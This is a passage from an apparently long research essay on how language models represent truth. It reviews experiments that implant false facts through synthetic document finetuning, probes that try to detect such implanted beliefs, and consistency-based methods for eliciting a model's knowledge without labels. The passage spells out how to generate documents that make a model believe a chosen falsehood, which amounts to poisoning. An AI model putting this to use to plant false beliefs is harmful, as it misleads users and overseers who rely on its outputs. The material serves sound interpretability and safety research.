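The same statements also tended to be unusually stable or unusually fragile across different models. We would expect this under Prediction 2, since models learn from much of the same text. But it is weak evidence, because all the models were tested on the same statements with the same kind of probe, and either could produce the agreement.

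### Truth, or what reliable sources say

Two readings of the signal remain. The signal may track truth through the corpus, with the model using everything it has read to work out what is probably true and the signal representing the result. Or it may track what reliable sources in the corpus say, or would say. Both readings predict the same signal wherever reliable sources are right, which covers nearly all the statements in these experiments.

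The results with fiction and role-play favour the second reading. A model that represents what a given source would assert can use the same mechanism for an encyclopaedia, a Tolkien novel or a chatbot that claims to be a god. The signal's transfer from statements about sums to statements about cities shows that it is more than a record of repeated sentences, but this fits both readings, because a reliable source would also get the sums right.

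Famous misconceptions can't be used to distinguish the two readings either, because a probe that marks them as false may be tracking the facts or expert opinion. A better test would use an error that experts shared. For decades before 1956, biology textbooks said that humans have 48 chromosomes, when the correct number is 46. Researchers could train a model only on text from before that year, train a probe on uncontroversial statements, and check how it rates the claim that humans have 48 chromosomes. Prediction 2 would fail if the probe regularly marked such errors as false. If it marked them as true, the prediction would pass, but either reading could still be correct, because the text may contain no evidence that would let even an ideal reasoner discover the mistake.

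The readings predict different results when every reliable source repeats an error that conflicts with other information in the same corpus. Suppose all reference works give a poet's correct dates of birth and death but have copied the same wrong age at death from an early biography. A model that can subtract could find the error. A probe should mark the stated age as false if the signal tracks the model's best estimate of the truth, and as true if it tracks what reliable sources say.

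Researchers could run the same test in Ravfogel and colleagues' toy world, where wrong attributes are random and no fact constrains any other. They could add facts that depend on each other, so that if A is in B and B is in C, A must be in C, and then make the most frequent answer to some questions inconsistent with the rest. The signal could then match either the frequent answer or the consistent one, but not both. Researchers can get similar control in a full-sized model by training it further on documents that all presuppose a chosen falsehood.

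## Can a model detect that it was trained on a consistent false world?

A model usually can't detect a false claim that is plausible and fits most of what it has learned, but a blatant falsehood tends to leave signs in its activations. This roughly matches Prediction 3. However, models also absorb falsehoods when clear evidence against them is available, so a lack of evidence can't fully explain why they absorb them.

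### Implanting a false fact

The most direct test uses synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which further trains a model on many generated documents that all presuppose a chosen claim, so that the model takes the claim as fact. Rowan Wang and colleagues described the method on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog in April 2025. Slocum, Minder and colleagues then used it in *Believe It or Not* (2025) to measure how deeply models come to believe such claims.

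The process starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the false claim is true, including background, supporting reasons and consequences. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance, a careful reader might ask whether the year would still be the same length, and the description can include an answer. A language model then lists types of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It proposes specific documents of each type, then writes and revises each one.

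Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents for each claim, each about 500 tokens long, and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model from Meta, to predict all this text, as in pretraining. The web pages and a special marker at the start of each synthetic document kept the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations.

They implanted 24 claims, one at a time, and grouped them by how badly each one conflicted with what the model already knew. The grouping depends partly on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training text ends.

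| Class | Example | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing in the training text |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Reports of the event, but no basic knowledge |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on closer inspection |
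| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic science |

### Using and defending the claim

Slocum and colleagues say a model believes an implanted claim to the extent that it treats the claim like something it learned in pretraining. They first checked whether models used the claims in tasks that didn't ask about them. One model had learned that cakes bake at 450°F, though the usual temperature is 350°F. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, since hotter ovens wear out sooner.

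The models applied the implanted claims in most such tasks, though less reliably when the claims were egregious. A model that had learned the inverse-cube law used it when estimating how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Another had learned that traders unconsciously prefer prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When a user asked it to fix a trading program, it built the theory into its plan and credited an economist who doesn't exist. Models that had read only paraphrases of the original description, instead of varied documents, did about as well on direct questions but much worse when the claim was only indirectly relevant.

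The next tests challenged the claims. In one, a system prompt told the models that their recent training had included something false and that they should answer from common sense and first principles. This lowered their belief only slightly. In another, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the claim for four turns, pointing out contradictions. The models often held their position and tried to persuade Claude, citing details from the false world.

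In a third test, models had to find the errors in a text that contained the implanted claim. They usually missed the claim unless it was among the least plausible. The model with the inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model could still use the real law, but whether it did depended on the question.

Simpler methods worked less well. Models that received the false claim only in a prompt used it in their answers but often gave it up when challenged. A technique that edits individual associations in a model's parameters failed to produce a coherent belief.

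### Looking for the falsehood in the activations

A model could defend a claim while its activations still represented the claim as false. To test for this, Slocum and colleagues trained an ordinary truth probe on general knowledge and applied it to the implanted claims. The probe usually rated the implanted falsehood as true and the real fact as false, except for the most egregious falsehoods.

This result leaves open whether some other direction in the activations still separates the implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. To search for one, they trained a new probe on many implanted claims, using the correct answers as labels. They used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in it with the same method. They implanted nothing about 20 other subjects, for a total of 60, each with a true statement and a false one.

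| Subjects | The probe should call true | The probe should call false |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with a false fact implanted | The real fact | What the documents taught |
| 20 with a true fact implanted | What the documents taught | An alternative |
| 20 left alone | The real fact | An alternative |

Because some of the implanted facts are true, the probe can't succeed by rejecting everything the documents taught, which would catch every implanted falsehood but also reject the implanted truths. A direction that follows the model's new beliefs would classify the implanted truths and the untouched subjects correctly but accept the implanted falsehoods. To do well on all three, the probe needs a direction that separates true from false regardless of what the documents taught.

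Slocum and colleagues trained the probe on 59 subjects and tested it on the sixtieth, then repeated this with a different subject left out each time, so they never tested the probe on a claim from its training data. It missed every falsehood about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events, but caught most of the other falsehoods.

The probe's failures are stronger evidence than its successes about whether a model can detect false training text. The researchers gave the probe their answers for 59 other subjects, but a model has no such answers for its own training text. If the probe fails even with this help, the model is unlikely to find the falsehood by a similar method. A success shows that the activations contain a usable difference, though the model may never use it.

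In some cases, such a probe may be detecting something other than falsehood. To see what it relies on, Slocum and colleagues split its direction into more interpretable parts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe activations as combinations of recurring features. Some of the features responded to false statements and conspiracy theories. Others responded to hypothetical scenarios, such as a snail crawling around the moon, or to things being normal or conventional. Words that express surprise were much more common in the synthetic documents than on ordinary web pages, so the probe may have been responding to how unusual a claim sounded.

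### How well this fits the prediction

According to Prediction 3, how easily a model can detect a falsehood depends on how much the falsehood clashes with the rest of what the model knows. The order of the four classes fits this. In a second analysis that doesn't depend on the classes, Slocum and colleagues gave the model multiple-choice questions about each claim before any finetuning and measured the probability it gave to the false answer. This probability predicted how well the implanting would work, with an *r*² of nearly 0.6 on most of their measures. The model's own 1-to-10 rating of each claim's plausibility was a weaker predictor.

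The probability the model gives to a claim combines how likely the claim seemed in advance with how badly it fits everything else, so it isn't quite the quantity in the prediction. Still, a claim that conflicts with a large body of knowledge will usually get a low probability for both reasons.

For events after the cutoff, the prediction is almost true by definition, since the training data contains nothing that could contradict the claim. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, make the same point about lie detectors. A detector could catch a model that says something it believes to be false, but they wouldn't expect it to catch an honest mistake about an event missing from the model's training data. The evidence for this class is also a little unreliable, because Slocum and colleagues' published list of false facts includes attacks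 on Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, which did happen.

The three missed falsehoods about earlier events are a stronger result than the prediction requires. Dustin Johnson did join LIV Golf in 2022, and the model's training text must have included reports of it. Forty thousand documents that presuppose the opposite apparently outweighed a fact that little else depends on. An inverse-cube law of gravity, by contrast, conflicts with facts throughout mechanics and astronomy.

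Training on a falsehood can also change related beliefs, which would reduce the clash. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts* used probes to track these changes in two smaller models. In the 3-billion-parameter model, related beliefs shifted in the expected direction, but unrelated beliefs shifted too. In the 8-billion-parameter model, unrelated beliefs were more stable, but related beliefs didn't always shift much.

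### Falsehoods with a warning attached

According to the two-world argument, a model can't correct a falsehood when nothing in its text counts against it. Slocum and colleagues also tested models on text that did include contrary evidence. They began every synthetic document with a notice that it was meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version of the notice summarised the false story and identified exactly which parts were untrue. Both versions weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones.

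The model could understand the notices, since it easily recognised that the documents weren't trustworthy when the researchers showed it the documents and asked. Even without a notice, the original Llama model rated most of the documents as highly likely to be machine-written, but still learned from them. It also made no difference whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. This is some evidence against the idea that a model's truth signal follows reliable sources, although a model might weigh sources differently during pretraining.

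Underdetermination can't explain these results because the notices indicated which world the model was in. A better explanation is that training adjusts the parameters to make the text more probable, whether or not the text comes with a warning. Even if a model can recognize that a document is false, it doesn't necessarily do so while learning from it.

Slocum and colleagues did prevent the false beliefs when they trained a model on conversations in which a system prompt called the claims false and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the prompt, the model no longer asserted the claims. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. The same instruction worked less well at the top of documents.

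### Do stronger models notice more?

If stronger models find inconsistencies that weaker ones miss, as the rival view holds, falsehoods should be harder to implant in larger models. Slocum and colleagues tested this on open models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, using six claims, two from each class except events after the cutoff. Larger models believed the claims at least as strongly as smaller ones. In OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, which they trained on conversations instead of documents, the largest model believed them most strongly.

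Longer reasoning didn't help either. The researchers implanted the same six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and told it to think critically and look for contradictions. They varied its reasoning in four ways, for example by asking for up to 30 steps or by forcing it to use an exact number of tokens. None of these consistently reduced belief. In one case, the model acknowledged that 350°F was the common advice for cakes, then settled on 450°F.

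The model switched positions partway through its reasoning at most 10% of the time. When it did, it usually moved towards the truth on egregiously false claims and away from it on more plausible ones. Longer reasoning therefore sometimes helps when the model has strong evidence against a claim, but when it has little, reasoning can just as easily lead it to the falsehood.

These results count against the rival view, but they don't refute it. Larger models learn more from the same number of documents, which could hide any improvement in noticing contradictions. Slocum and colleagues also point out that nobody had trained these models to question their own beliefs, so the models may have had an ability they didn't use. The comparisons across sizes relied on the models' answers, and the probe that had access to the truth was used on only one small model, so neither can show whether larger models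 keep a clearer internal record of what is false.

Current models are far more capable than GPT-4.1, which came out in April 2025, and they might notice more, particularly if their developers reward them for finding errors in what they have learned. Knowing about the method doesn't seem to be enough to prevent a model from believing the false claims. Before implanting the claims, Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of the blog post that described SDF, and it came to believe them just as strongly as it would have without this training.

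### Traces that don't depend on truth

A linear probe can miss information that is in the activations, as the first linear probes did with the Othello board. So a different kind of classifier, or one that combined several layers, might find the falsehoods that Slocum and colleagues' probe missed.

Finetuning also leaves traces unrelated to truth. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared models' activations before and after training on a narrow subject, using the first few tokens of ordinary web text. For a model trained on false facts about cakes, the differences translated into words such as "culinary". Adding the differences to the finetuned model's activations made it write text that resembled its training documents.

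An AI agent used this information to try to work out what each of 33 models had learned, including 20 with implanted falsehoods. With five questions to each model, the agent identified at least the general subject in 91% of cases. An agent without the information did so in only 39% of cases, even with 50 questions. The method requires a copy of the model from before the finetuning, so a model couldn't use it to examine itself.

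The traces mostly show what the training was about. Slocum and colleagues told some of their models that they had recently learned something false and asked what it was, then asked again with "true" instead of "false". The models mentioned the implanted claim about equally often in both cases. They mentioned it more often when asked whether they held any surprising beliefs, probably because the training documents often called the claim surprising.

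Web pages in the training mix reduce these traces. When Minder and colleagues added as many web pages as synthetic documents, agents scored no more than 2 out of 5 on average, where 2 means naming only the general subject. Slocum and colleagues used the same proportion in their main experiments, but left out the web pages to save computation when they implanted 20 true and 20 false facts together. They relied mainly on the implanted truths to avoid mistaking a trace of training for a sign of falsehood.

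They also trained a probe without the implanted truths, so it could use such traces. It detected more of the falsehoods about events before the cutoff but still missed all those about later events.

### Learning a false world from the start

SDF begins with a model that has already learned about the real world from trillions of words. A model trained on the falsehood from the start would have no true version to overwrite. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) comes closer to this case by training small models from scratch on text in which half the answers are wrong.

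In the main experiment, each of 5,000 mathematics problems appears twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In one version, the errors are random. In another, they all follow a single false rule for each type of problem, so the false mathematics is as regular as the true kind. Krestnikov then measured how much probability the model gave to the correct solution, as a share of the total for that solution and every wrong one the error generator could produce:

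share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(incorrect)]

A model that reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores 50%. Trained on text with random errors, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, so it somewhat favoured the truth. Trained on text with a consistent false rule, models of four sizes scored between 43.5% and 48.8%. These scores were closer to 50% when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, so the models showed no preference. Models of up to 3 billion parameters scored similarly, with 49% to 51% for consistent errors and 54% to 57% for random ones.

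Krestnikov originally explained the difference by compression, arguing that a learner can store one false rule in little space but has to memorise random errors one by one. Krestnikov has since withdrawn this claim because two experiments designed to confirm it failed to do so. Whether the model can predict the error seems to matter more. In one test, a digit in the problem determined which of ten wrong adjustments the solution used. Once models could learn this connection, the correct solution's share fell to between 43% and 45%.

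One consistent error did lose to the truth. It changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the rest correct, and the 86-million-parameter model's preference for the correct version was 55.6%. The model may have detected that multiplication worked differently elsewhere in the same solution, which would fit Prediction 3, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation.

The experiment also worked with ordinary prose. Krestnikov took 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia and made an altered copy that replaced "France" with "Japan" everywhere, "Paris" with "Tokyo", and so on. Models trained on an equal mix of both preferred the real version in 46% to 49% of pairs, about what they would get by guessing. If every name had a unique replacement and nothing else in the text revealed the change, the altered text would be a version of Putnam's permutation, and reading could not show which version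 was about the actual France.

The model's preference depends heavily on how often each version appears in its training text. In the mathematics experiment, the model preferred the consistent false solutions in 72% of pairs when they made up 60% of the text, and in 90% of pairs when they made up 80%.

These models are tiny by current standards, and they were trained on both the true and false versions of everything. A full test would train a large model only on the altered text, with a false but internally consistent history or science. Krestnikov's results don't show how such a model would handle a contradiction several steps removed from anything in its training text.

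### False facts in the prompt

SDF requires new training for every false claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to make one model believe any claim that appears in a special slot in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, and stated the relevant fact in the slot before each document. They then gave it false facts that had not appeared in training.

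A response counted only if it treated the claim as true and never mentioned the prompt as the source. On simple questions, the original model did this 9% of the time. The figure was 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the rates were lower on false facts from public datasets.

Sutradhar and Roger looked for signs of disbelief using a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle layers into the words they point towards. They measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "incorrect" came up while the model answered. These words were prominent when the original model received a false fact. In the trained model, they were no more prominent for false facts than for true ones. A model that had learned a single falsehood through SDF showed no sign of disbelief in it, but still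 showed signs of disbelief in other falsehoods.

This makes it harder to use such signals to test Prediction 3. The trained model had read no documents about the new claim, so its parameters presumably still contained the evidence against it. But it had learned to trust whatever appeared in the slot, so it stopped objecting and the internal signs of disbelief disappeared too. The absence of these signs therefore doesn't show that a model lacks contrary evidence. When a user twice insisted that the claim was wrong, this model gave way more often than models trained with SDF, which suggests that it could still retrieve the true version.

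Falsehoods about events after the cutoff are the easiest to hide from a probe after SDF, but they were among the hardest for Sutradhar and Roger's model to present as its own knowledge. The model had no memory of these events, so it tended to mention the prompt as its source.

Even an ordinary prompt may change what a model believes if the claim is plausible enough. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and then found it very difficult to convince Gemini otherwise. They think its belief about its identity had really changed. When they gave it more theatrical roles, such as a secret service agent lying to the president, it almost always abandoned the role once they told it to stop role-playing. Gemini had also rated those scenarios as much less realistic than the prompt about Qwen.

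### When the truth looks invented

A model that judges claims by how well they fit its knowledge will sometimes reject true ones. Slocum and colleagues ran into this with events after the cutoff. They had picked newsworthy events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria in December 2024, and most of their false versions said that the event hadn't happened. Since the real events were surprising, the original Llama model already tended to favour the false versions before any finetuning. (It also declined to answer about half of the open-ended questions, on the grounds that the events came after its cutoff.)

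A probe that uses normality as a sign of truth could have the same problem. It might correctly flag an invented law of gravity as false, but it could also flag a real coup or an unexpected discovery.

Models can reject the current date. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described trying to convince Google's Gemini 3 that the year was 2025. Its training text ended earlier, and it accused him of trying to trick it. When he showed it news articles and images, it called them fake and pointed to details as supposed evidence. It accepted the date only after he turned on its web search.

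## Is internal consistency enough to train a truthful model?

Training a model to be consistent works surprisingly well when truth is already the most prominent pattern the model has learned. When another pattern is more prominent, this training tends to pick up that pattern instead, roughly in line with Prediction 4. Philosophers debated a similar question about human beliefs long before language models existed.

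### Russell's objection

According to the coherence theory of truth, a statement is true if it fits with a particular set of other statements. In 1907, the philosopher Bertrand Russell objected that many sets of statements are equally coherent even though they contradict one another. *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example that "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" fits one set and "Jane Austen died in her bed" fits another. Russell thought that a novelist with enough imagination could invent a whole past for the world that agreed with everything people know. In *The Analysis of Mind*, he wrote that most people had come to accept that beliefs "must be tested by observation".

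Defenders of the theory reply that a true statement has to fit with what people actually believe, and nobody believes the story about the hanging. Ralph Walker answered in 1989 that an invented set can also include claims about belief, such as "People believe that Jane Austen was hanged". Defenders then seem to need a fact outside all the sets to say which one people actually believe.

Most coherence theorists today defend a weaker claim, that coherence makes beliefs justified. In 1985, Laurence BonJour tried to build observation into a theory of this kind. Some beliefs, such as the belief that a red book is on the desk, occur to people without reasoning. BonJour required a justified set of beliefs to include some like this, and to imply that such beliefs are usually true.

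In *Haack on Justification and Experience*, BonJour (1997) gave up the coherence theory. He conceded that an invented set of beliefs can also meet the requirement, because it can contain its own claims about what people have observed. He had hoped that an invented set would fail once somebody tried to live by it, since the observations it described would not occur. But noticing this requires direct awareness of which beliefs do occur, and a theory based only on coherence can't appeal to that.

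A model trained only on text is in much the same position, because a corpus describing a false world would also contain false reports of observations that fit that world.

These objections don't rule out a more modest view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, some philosophers hold that coherence can strengthen beliefs that already have some credibility, though it can't justify beliefs from nothing. If a model's judgements start out somewhat better than chance, making them consistent might therefore improve them.

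### A probe trained for consistency

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find out what a model knows without relying on human labels, which may be wrong, or on the model's answers, which may repeat human errors. Their method, contrast-consistent search, trains a probe without changing the model. It uses the fact that the answer to a clear question can't be both "yes" and "no".

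For the question "Are cats mammals?", the researchers run the model on two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and record the activations for each. The most obvious difference between these activations is which word came last. To remove it, they subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". The probe then assigns each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average of this loss over all the questions:

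loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second measures confidence. Without it, the probe could assign 0.5 to everything, which would be consistent but useless.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
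| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

A confident "yes" and a confident "no" have the same loss. The method therefore sorts the texts into two groups without determining which group is true. When Burns and colleagues measured accuracy, they used the correct answers to choose the more accurate of the two ways to label the groups. They note that conjunctions could identify the true group without labels. If A is in one group and B is in the other, one of them is false, so "A and B" is false. Whichever group contains "A and B" must then be the false one.

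Across five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. A probe trained on correct labels scored 83.7%. The method also seemed to resist misleading prompts. When Burns and colleagues began the prompt with a series of wrong answers, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe still scored 83.8%.

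### Other features that satisfy the loss

Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth were likely to be consistent in this way. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. For example, a probe could assign p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 to every question with an even number of letters, and the reverse to every question with an odd number. The two probabilities would always add up to 1 and the smaller would always be 0, so the loss would be zero.

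The same construction works for any way of answering the questions. A second theorem extends this to probes that are less than certain. Starting from any probe, one can reverse its answers to any selection of questions without changing the loss. (This theorem uses a slightly corrected version of the loss.)

These probes exist mathematically, but a linear probe may not be able to express them, and training might never find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested which features the method finds in practice. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest.

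Contrast-consistent search and two other unsupervised methods classified the reviews well until each prompt had "Banana" or "Shed" added to the end. All three then fell to 50% accuracy, which is chance. The two other methods had sorted the prompts by the added word. Contrast-consistent search often did the same with perfect accuracy, depending on the probe's random starting point.

Real data rarely contains anything so artificial, so the next experiment added an opinion to each prompt. The prompt described a character called Alice as an expert on film reviews and included her verdict, which the researchers had chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's verdict instead of whether the review was positive. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove the probes had found a representation of Alice's beliefs. The probes might only have detected whether the last word of the text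 matched the word in her verdict.

In a third experiment, the prompt left out the verdict and showed Alice sorting texts by topic. She was always correct except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half the probes trained by contrast-consistent search gave the wrong answers that Alice would have given, but they did well on other topics. The other unsupervised methods mostly classified the company texts correctly.

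In all these experiments, probes trained on correct labels worked well, so the activations still contained the right answer, but consistency alone wasn't enough to identify it.

Stricter rules of logic might eliminate a feature like "Banana", but not the consistent beliefs of a character or a community. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict what they write. Collin Burns has suggested that a model may have only a few such features, in which case researchers could list them and work out which one represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be many. The experiments in which a truth direction reversed during role-play suggest that separating these features could be difficult.

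### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, trained models on labels that the models had produced themselves. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), takes a set of unlabelled claims and searches for the true-or-false labels with the highest score:

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

Here D is the set of claims with their labels. P(D) is mutual predictability, which measures how well the model can predict each label from the others. It is the sum, over all claims, of the log probability the model assigns to a claim's label when given all the other claims and their labels. I(D) counts logical contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

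Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 can't both be true, and claims 3 and 4 can't both be true either. The table shows four of the sixteen possible labellings, using invented probabilities and α = 1.

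| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | P(D) | Contradictions | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.9 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.6 | −2.04 | 0 | −2.04 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.3 | −4.82 | 0 | −4.82 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 2 | −2.21 |

The first labelling and its exact reverse are both free of contradictions, so logical consistency doesn't favour either. The first is selected only because the model already has a concept of harmlessness that covers both honesty and correct code. If its training data had consistently treated lying and hacking as harmless, the reverse would have been selected.

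The last labelling is the easiest to predict because all its labels are the same. Its two contradictions rule it out here, but Wen and colleagues start with α = 50, which makes contradictions count for much less. The last labelling would then score higher than the first (−12.3 compared with −21.1). The algorithm therefore also repairs contradictions directly.

There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label 1,000 claims, which is far too many to check. The algorithm usually starts with eight random labels. It then picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score improves. Sometimes it also keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it escape a bad start, but it does this less often as the search goes on. Finally, the researchers train the model on the finished labels.

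### Results without outside labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and on GSM8K, where the model had to judge proposed solutions to school mathematics problems. They also gave the model pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which the man had written. The table shows the accuracy of Llama models after training on different labels, and of probes trained by contrast-consistent search.

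| Method | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Author's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on correct labels | 92.0% | 78.1% | 80.5% |
| Training on ICM labels | 90.9% | 77.0% | 79.7% |
| Training on GPT-4o's majority-vote labels | 81.9% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 63.0% | 67.0% | not reported |

The researchers found these results suspiciously good, so they removed the correct labels from their files and reran the experiment. One of them also reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model. On the blog posts, five human annotators were right only 60% of the time, so the model's own labels were much more accurate than human labels would have been.

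ICM's result on TruthfulQA is encouraging because the benchmark tests popular misconceptions. ICM should have done badly if the most prominent labelling had been "what most people say". But the corpus also contains corrections of famous misconceptions, so the result may not extend to errors that nobody has corrected.

In another test, Wen and colleagues compared ICM's labels with equally accurate labels whose errors were randomly placed. ICM's labels worked much better. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's understanding more closely. If so, their errors are also likely to be ones the model already tended to make, and training on them would reinforce those errors.

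The researchers also trained an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. ICM labelled 5,000 pairs of responses according to which was more helpful, harmless and honest. The researchers used these labels to train a reward model, a network that scores responses, and then trained the assistant to get high scores from it. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with high-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. A different reward model judged both assistants on overall quality, so the results don't show how truthful either was.

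ICM failed on a task that Wen and colleagues had designed to be impossible. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked Llama which of two poems was better without telling it about this preference. The labels were no better than chance. Knowledge of poetry couldn't help the model because the correct answer depended on one person's taste.

### When something else is more prominent

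The poem experiment only removed information about the right answer. A stronger test of Prediction 4 adds a rival pattern while leaving the right answer available, as Farquhar and colleagues did with Alice. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports more realistic tests of this kind on a wider range of methods.

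They included contrast-consistent search but replaced ICM with a method that needs less compute, in which a model labels the claims and then relabels them over several rounds, using its previous labels as examples. Earlier work had found that this produces labels about as accurate as ICM's. They also tested probes trained on easy questions with known answers, hoping these would work on harder questions.

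In the mathematics test, the model saw one correct and one incorrect solution to a GSM8K problem and had to say which was better. The researchers added a sentence in which the user mentioned a professor's answer, which matched a randomly chosen solution. This reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to a random solution changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points. Rewriting a solution in the past or future tense usually changed accuracy by less than 2 points.

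The second test used LIAR, a collection of political statements with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. When the question was whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched political leaning better than accuracy, as they should have. When the question was whether the statement was factually correct, almost every method's answers still matched political leaning better. The exceptions combined many probes, each based on a different major direction in the activations.

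Canavan and colleagues found a similar pattern in Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites. They asked whether each comment was sexually explicit. For every method except the substitute for ICM, the answers matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better.

These results fit Prediction 4, but they have a weakness as a test of it. The professor's opinion did more damage than punctuation, and Canavan and colleagues infer from this that it is more prominent. If researchers measure prominence only by which pattern the method finds, the prediction can never fail, so they need to measure prominence separately before they apply the method. Farquhar and colleagues' plots offer one way to do this. In the experiments with "Banana" and Alice's verdict, the activations visibly separated more by the added feature than by the review.

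The rival patterns were also fairly simple. For a more direct test, researchers could implant a detailed false world in a model, run ICM on claims about it, and check whether the labels match the false world or the actual one. Since ordinary truth probes usually rate implanted falsehoods as true, ICM's labels would probably match the false world. Prediction 4 would fail if they reliably matched the actual one.

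Consistency methods have two other weaknesses, which can appear even without a rival pattern. The first arises when nearly all the training examples have the same label. If every proposed answer is correct, "Yes" is always true and "No" is always false. Subtracting the average "Yes" and "No" activations then removes the signal for truth along with the signal for the last word.

Contrast-consistent search did worse on GSM8K when all the training solutions were correct, as one would expect. Surprisingly, it did at least as well as usual when they were all incorrect. In a test of detecting malicious computer commands, at least 99% of the training examples were safe. No method that learned from these examples scored above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

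The second weakness is overconfidence when a question has no correct answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed the mathematics solutions with political opinions, such as views on the right to bear arms. An ideal method would have scored the opinions midway between true and false, but all the methods gave them scores about as confident as those for the mathematics.

No method was reliable on any of the three challenges. Combining several probes, or combining consistency with labels for easy questions, helped only in some cases. Canavan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 models, which are old by current standards, and some of their datasets were unrealistic. But they also point out a danger that would remain with better models, which is that people would most want to use these methods where they have no correct labels, and so may not notice when a method has failed.

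### Agreement between samples and models

Another consistency signal comes from asking a model the same question several times, or asking several models, and comparing the answers. Courts do something similar when they rely on several witnesses who tell the same story.

Suppose ten witnesses say that a car was red. Each would say "red" 60% of the time if the car was red and 40% of the time if it wasn't. If the witnesses are independent, each report multiplies the odds that the car was red by 60/40, or 1.5, so all ten multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. But if nine of them repeated what the first one said, the ten reports multiply the odds by only 1.5. And if each witness was equally likely to say "red" whatever the car's colour, their agreement is no evidence that it was red. Roche, in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, accepts that agreement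 supports a claim only if the witnesses have some individual credibility, but argues that coherence theorists can accept this too.

Samples from one model are not independent evidence. They vary because the model chooses its words partly at random, but they all depend on the same training.

Semantic entropy uses this variation to detect invented answers. Researchers ask the model the same question several times and group the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's in Paris" count as the same answer. If a share *p*ₖ of the answers has meaning *k*, the entropy is

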